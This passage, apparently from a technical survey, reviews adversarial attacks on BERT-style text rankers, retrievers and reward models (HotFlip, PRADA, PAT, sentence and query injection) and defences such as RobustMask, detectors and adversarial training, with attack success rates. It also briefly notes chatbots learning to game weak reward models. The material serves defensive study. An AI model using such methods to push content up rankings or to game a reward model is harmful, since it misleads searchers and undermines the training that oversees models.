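For a 58-word passage with six visible words, α is about one in 40 million, so almost any lead would pass the test. The paper's claim to certify over 20% of top-ten candidates against changes to 30% of their words therefore doesn't follow. RobustMask also estimates β from random alterations, but a guarantee has to cover the worst one. A valid version would leave out α and set β to its maximum of 1. The 10th-ranked document would then need to lead the next by 0.89 on a 0-to-1 scale, which must be rare.

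The tests with real attacks don't depend on the proof. The table shows how often attacks on a BERT reranker succeeded at the top-ten boundary on a 2019 TREC collection. The paper labels these figures defence success rates in its heading but discusses them as attack success rates. Collision is an older attack that adds fluent text to a document.

| Defence | Inserted query | Collision | PAT | PRADA |
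|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.9% | 51.2% | 29.3% | 78.6% |
| PGD training on word vectors | 73.8% | 75.6% | 31.7% | 38.1% |
| Training on PAT's documents | 57.1% | 43.9% | 26.8% | 31.0% |
| RobustMask, 60% masked | 33.3% | 22.0% | 14.6% | 33.3% |
| RobustMask, 90% masked | 11.9% | 9.8% | 9.8% | 23.8% |

The collection has only 43 judged queries, so small differences mean little. Still, RobustMask reduces the success of all four kinds of attack. PGD training halves PRADA's success but makes the ranker more vulnerable to Collision.

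RobustMask also reduces ranking quality much less than CertDR does. On MS MARCO, masking 60% of the words lowered MRR@10 from 34.3 to 34.1, compared with 31.9 for CertDR. However, RobustMask has to run the network many times per document. Liu and colleagues tested averages over 50 to 200 copies.

With 90% of the words masked for another ranker, the embedding model BGE, no attack got a document into the top ten. This result is hard to judge because the paper's table of ranking quality leaves out this version, and a ranker whose scores didn't depend on the documents at all would also resist every attack.

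### Detecting altered documents

A search engine could instead keep its ranker unchanged and discard suspicious documents before ranking. In *Defense of Adversarial Ranking Attack in Text Retrieval*, Chen, He and colleagues (2023) built a test set of about 164,000 passages that PRADA, PAT or IDEM had altered to rank higher under MiniLM. They compared four kinds of detector: a spam score, perplexity, a model that judges grammar, and classifiers trained on altered and original passages.

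The trained classifiers were almost perfect on attacks they had seen and close to guessing on most others. When half the passages were altered, a classifier based on RoBERTa (a language model similar to BERT) and trained on PRADA's passages was 99.8% accurate on PRADA, but 50.1% accurate on PAT and 49.9% on IDEM. The grammar model, which had seen no altered passages in training, was about 73% accurate overall but only about 58% on IDEM, which Chen and colleagues had designed to escape detection by people and algorithms.

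They then put up to three altered passages into each list of about 1,000 candidates, which lowered MiniLM's MRR@10 from 39.2 to 36.0. Each detector then removed the passages it flagged. Both RoBERTa versions in the table had trained on all three attacks.

| Detector | Accuracy when half the passages are altered | MRR@10 after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 36.0 |
| Spam score | 59.2% | 12.2 |
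| Perplexity | 61.4% | 27.3 |
| Grammar | 73.1% | 30.4 |
| RoBERTa, passage only | 98.0% | 38.4 |
| RoBERTa, passage and query | 99.4% | 34.5 |

Four of the five detectors do more harm than the attacks. Nearly all the candidates are genuine, so even a modest rate of false alarms removes many good passages. The perplexity filter wrongly flags about 26% of ordinary passages, or 260 in a list of 1,000, and catches at most three altered ones. Stricter thresholds avoid the damage only because the spam, perplexity and grammar filters then remove almost nothing.

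The classifier that also takes the query as input detects altered passages most accurately, but it makes the search results worse. Chen and colleagues explain that altered passages are made to look relevant, so a classifier that can compare them with the query learns to treat relevance as a sign of alteration.

### Five training methods for three kinds of model

Until 2026, studies of adversarial training for text rankers mostly tested it against a narrow range of attacks. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) compared five training methods against five attacks. It used a dense retriever based on BERT, a reranker based on Qwen3-0.6B, and a reward model based on Llama-3.2-3B. A reward model scores a chatbot's answers during the chatbot's training. All three models output a score for a text, so attacking any of them means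 trying to raise that score.

The five training methods were:

- **PGD:** a single gradient step on the word vectors, with the loss given earlier.
- **Rudimentary edits:** inserting, deleting or swapping characters, or duplicating, deleting or swapping words.
- **HotFlip:** gradient-guided word swaps.
- **Content injection:** adding an unrelated sentence to a text, or the query to an irrelevant passage.
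- **Paraphrasing:** rewording a text and training the model to give both versions similar scores.

For rudimentary edits, HotFlip and injected sentences, the developer makes one change to each text d in the batch to get d′, and adds a penalty to the ordinary loss:

w · ([s(d′) − s(d)]+)²

Here s is the model's score and w sets the strength of the training. The penalty is zero unless the change raises the score. When the change inserts the query into an irrelevant passage, the model is instead trained to rank that passage below the relevant one. A combined method uses everything except paraphrasing, which gave little protection.

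The attacks were much more thorough than the edits used in training. Tamber and colleagues tried to make irrelevant passages rank first, using rudimentary edits, HotFlip swaps, or replacement words suggested by a language model. Each step tested 256 variants and kept the best 16, for up to 512 steps. HotFlip needs the target's weights, while the other two need only its scores. Tamber and colleagues also injected sentences and queries, which takes no knowledge of the model and so comes closest to what an outsider could do. None of the attacks used a surrogate, so the study doesn't test transfer in the strict sense.

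The table shows selected results at medium training strength. Quality is the average nDCG@10 over 12 collections, on a scale from 0 to 100. An injected sentence counts as a success if it raises the score of a relevant passage by any amount.

| Model | Training | Quality | HotFlip: success, steps | Rudimentary edits: success, steps | Sentence injection: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retriever | Ordinary | 57.0 | 100%, 16.2 | 99.7%, 62.7 | 31.2% |
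| Retriever | PGD | 58.1 | 100%, 17.4 | 98.6%, 80.2 | 28.2% |
| Retriever | Combined | 57.7 | 100%, 24.2 | 93.5%, 163 | 10.4% |
| Reranker | Ordinary | 61.5 | 97.9%, 61.8 | 94.2%, 122 | 21.1% |
| Reranker | PGD | 62.2 | 97.6%, 76.2 | 91.1%, 168 | 20.1% |
| Reranker | HotFlip | 61.5 | 88.3%, 178 | 85.2%, 202 | 21.8% |
| Reranker | Injection | 61.9 | 100%, 52.4 | 96.2%, 112 | 0.20% |
| Reranker | Combined | 62.4 | 94.5%, 151 | 80.8%, 273 | 0.32% |

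PGD, which is closest to Mądry and colleagues' method, gives the retriever its best ranking quality but barely protects it against HotFlip. This fits the concern that perturbed vectors don't resemble real word swaps. At medium strength, the retriever's ε was only about 0.004, so the allowed region around a word's vector probably contains no other word's vector.

Combined training protects the reranker almost completely against injected sentences and raises its ranking quality by 0.9 points. The test sentences differed from those in training, but the kind of insertion was similar. HotFlip attacks still succeed 94.5% of the time.

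### Success rate and effort

Combined training barely lowers HotFlip's success rate against the reranker, but it raises the average attack length from 61.8 steps to 151, or from roughly 16,000 scored variants to 39,000. Tamber and colleagues count each failed attack as 512 steps in these averages. Among successful attacks alone, the average still rises from about 52 steps to 130.

The success rate doesn't show this difference because the attacker is allowed so many changes. In one of the paper's examples, an attack on the reranker makes 128 replacements, suggested by a language model, in a passage about trees. The second half of the passage then discusses coffee poisoning, and the passage ranks first for a query about whether caffeine is a narcotic. A good ranker should also score the changed passage higher than the original for that query, so no defence should prevent every attack of this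 kind.

A small limit can mislead in the other direction. Tamber and colleagues trained a retriever strongly on rudimentary edits, then attacked it with two search budgets:

| Search | Ordinary retriever | Retriever trained on rudimentary edits |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 128 steps, 64 variants each | 72.2% | 9.3% |
| Up to 512 steps, 256 variants each | 99.7% | 78.0% |

With the smaller search, the defence appears to stop almost all attacks. A real search service might block an attacker long before 8,000 queries, so the lower figure could be more relevant there, but an attacker with a copy of the model would not face that limit.

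### Protection that doesn't carry over

Tamber and colleagues tested which defences generalise by training each model at several strengths and checking whether each attack became harder as the strength increased. They measured this with a rank correlation, which is 1 if robustness always rises with training strength and −1 if it always falls.

Defences against one kind of edit often helped against another. For the reranker, training on rudimentary edits correlated with the number of steps an attack needed (0.94 for rudimentary attacks, 0.81 for HotFlip and 0.53 for replacements suggested by a language model). But injected sentences became more successful as this training got stronger. Strong PGD training raised the success rate of injected queries from 3.1% to 4.9%. Injection training, in turn, made the reranker slightly easier to attack with HotFlip, which needed 52.4 steps instead of 61.8.

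This may be because small edits damage the original text, while an injected sentence leaves it intact and adds to it. A ranker could learn to ignore spelling errors and odd words without learning that an unrelated sentence should not help. The study doesn't test this explanation, and the reward model is an exception, since injection training also protected it against swaps, more than PGD did.

Combined training reduced HotFlip's success rate against the reward model from 95.3% to 64.7%, while average accuracy fell from 63.3% to 62.9%. A chatbot trained with a weak reward model can learn to give answers that score well without being good. Tamber and colleagues therefore trained versions of an 8-billion-parameter chatbot with ordinary and adversarially trained reward models of the same size. A language model judge preferred answers from the chatbot trained with the adversarially trained reward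 model in about 46% of comparisons and answers from the one trained with the ordinary reward model in 39% to 43%, with the rest tied.

### Why ranking quality can rise

Adversarial training usually made image rankers worse on unaltered images, and even ARAFT lowered R@1 by 12 to 14 points. PIAT and most of Tamber and colleagues' methods for retrievers and rerankers improved ranking quality or left it about the same. Liu and colleagues attribute PIAT's results to its use of unlabelled documents, but Tamber and colleagues do not explain their gains.

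Part of the difference may come from how the text rankers' developers chose the training strength. They aimed for the medium setting with the lowest loss on unaltered validation data, which favoured settings that did not harm ordinary ranking. Developers of image defences usually fix a perturbation budget first and accept whatever harm it does to ordinary performance. The text rankers also gained less robustness. HotFlip still succeeds against the PGD-trained retriever every time, whereas ARAFT raised R@1 under a small attack from zero to nearly 50%.

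Alternatively, small perturbations of word vectors may mainly reduce overfitting, as perturbing stored vectors seemed to do in He and colleagues' recommender. Tamber and colleagues note that the closest earlier work on retrievers used single-step perturbations to improve ordinary search, not to resist attacks. The overfitting explanation remains a conjecture for rankers.

Adversarial training can also lower ranking quality. In the RobustMask study, PGD training lowered a BERT reranker's nDCG@10 from 71.0 to 66.8. Stronger HotFlip training reduced the average score of Tamber and colleagues' retriever from 57.0 to 56.3. Their strongest PGD training left the average slightly above the original, at 57.3, but the retriever's score on Natural Questions fell from 51.6 to 42.5. Gains on other collections, such as one for fact-checking, offset that loss in the average.
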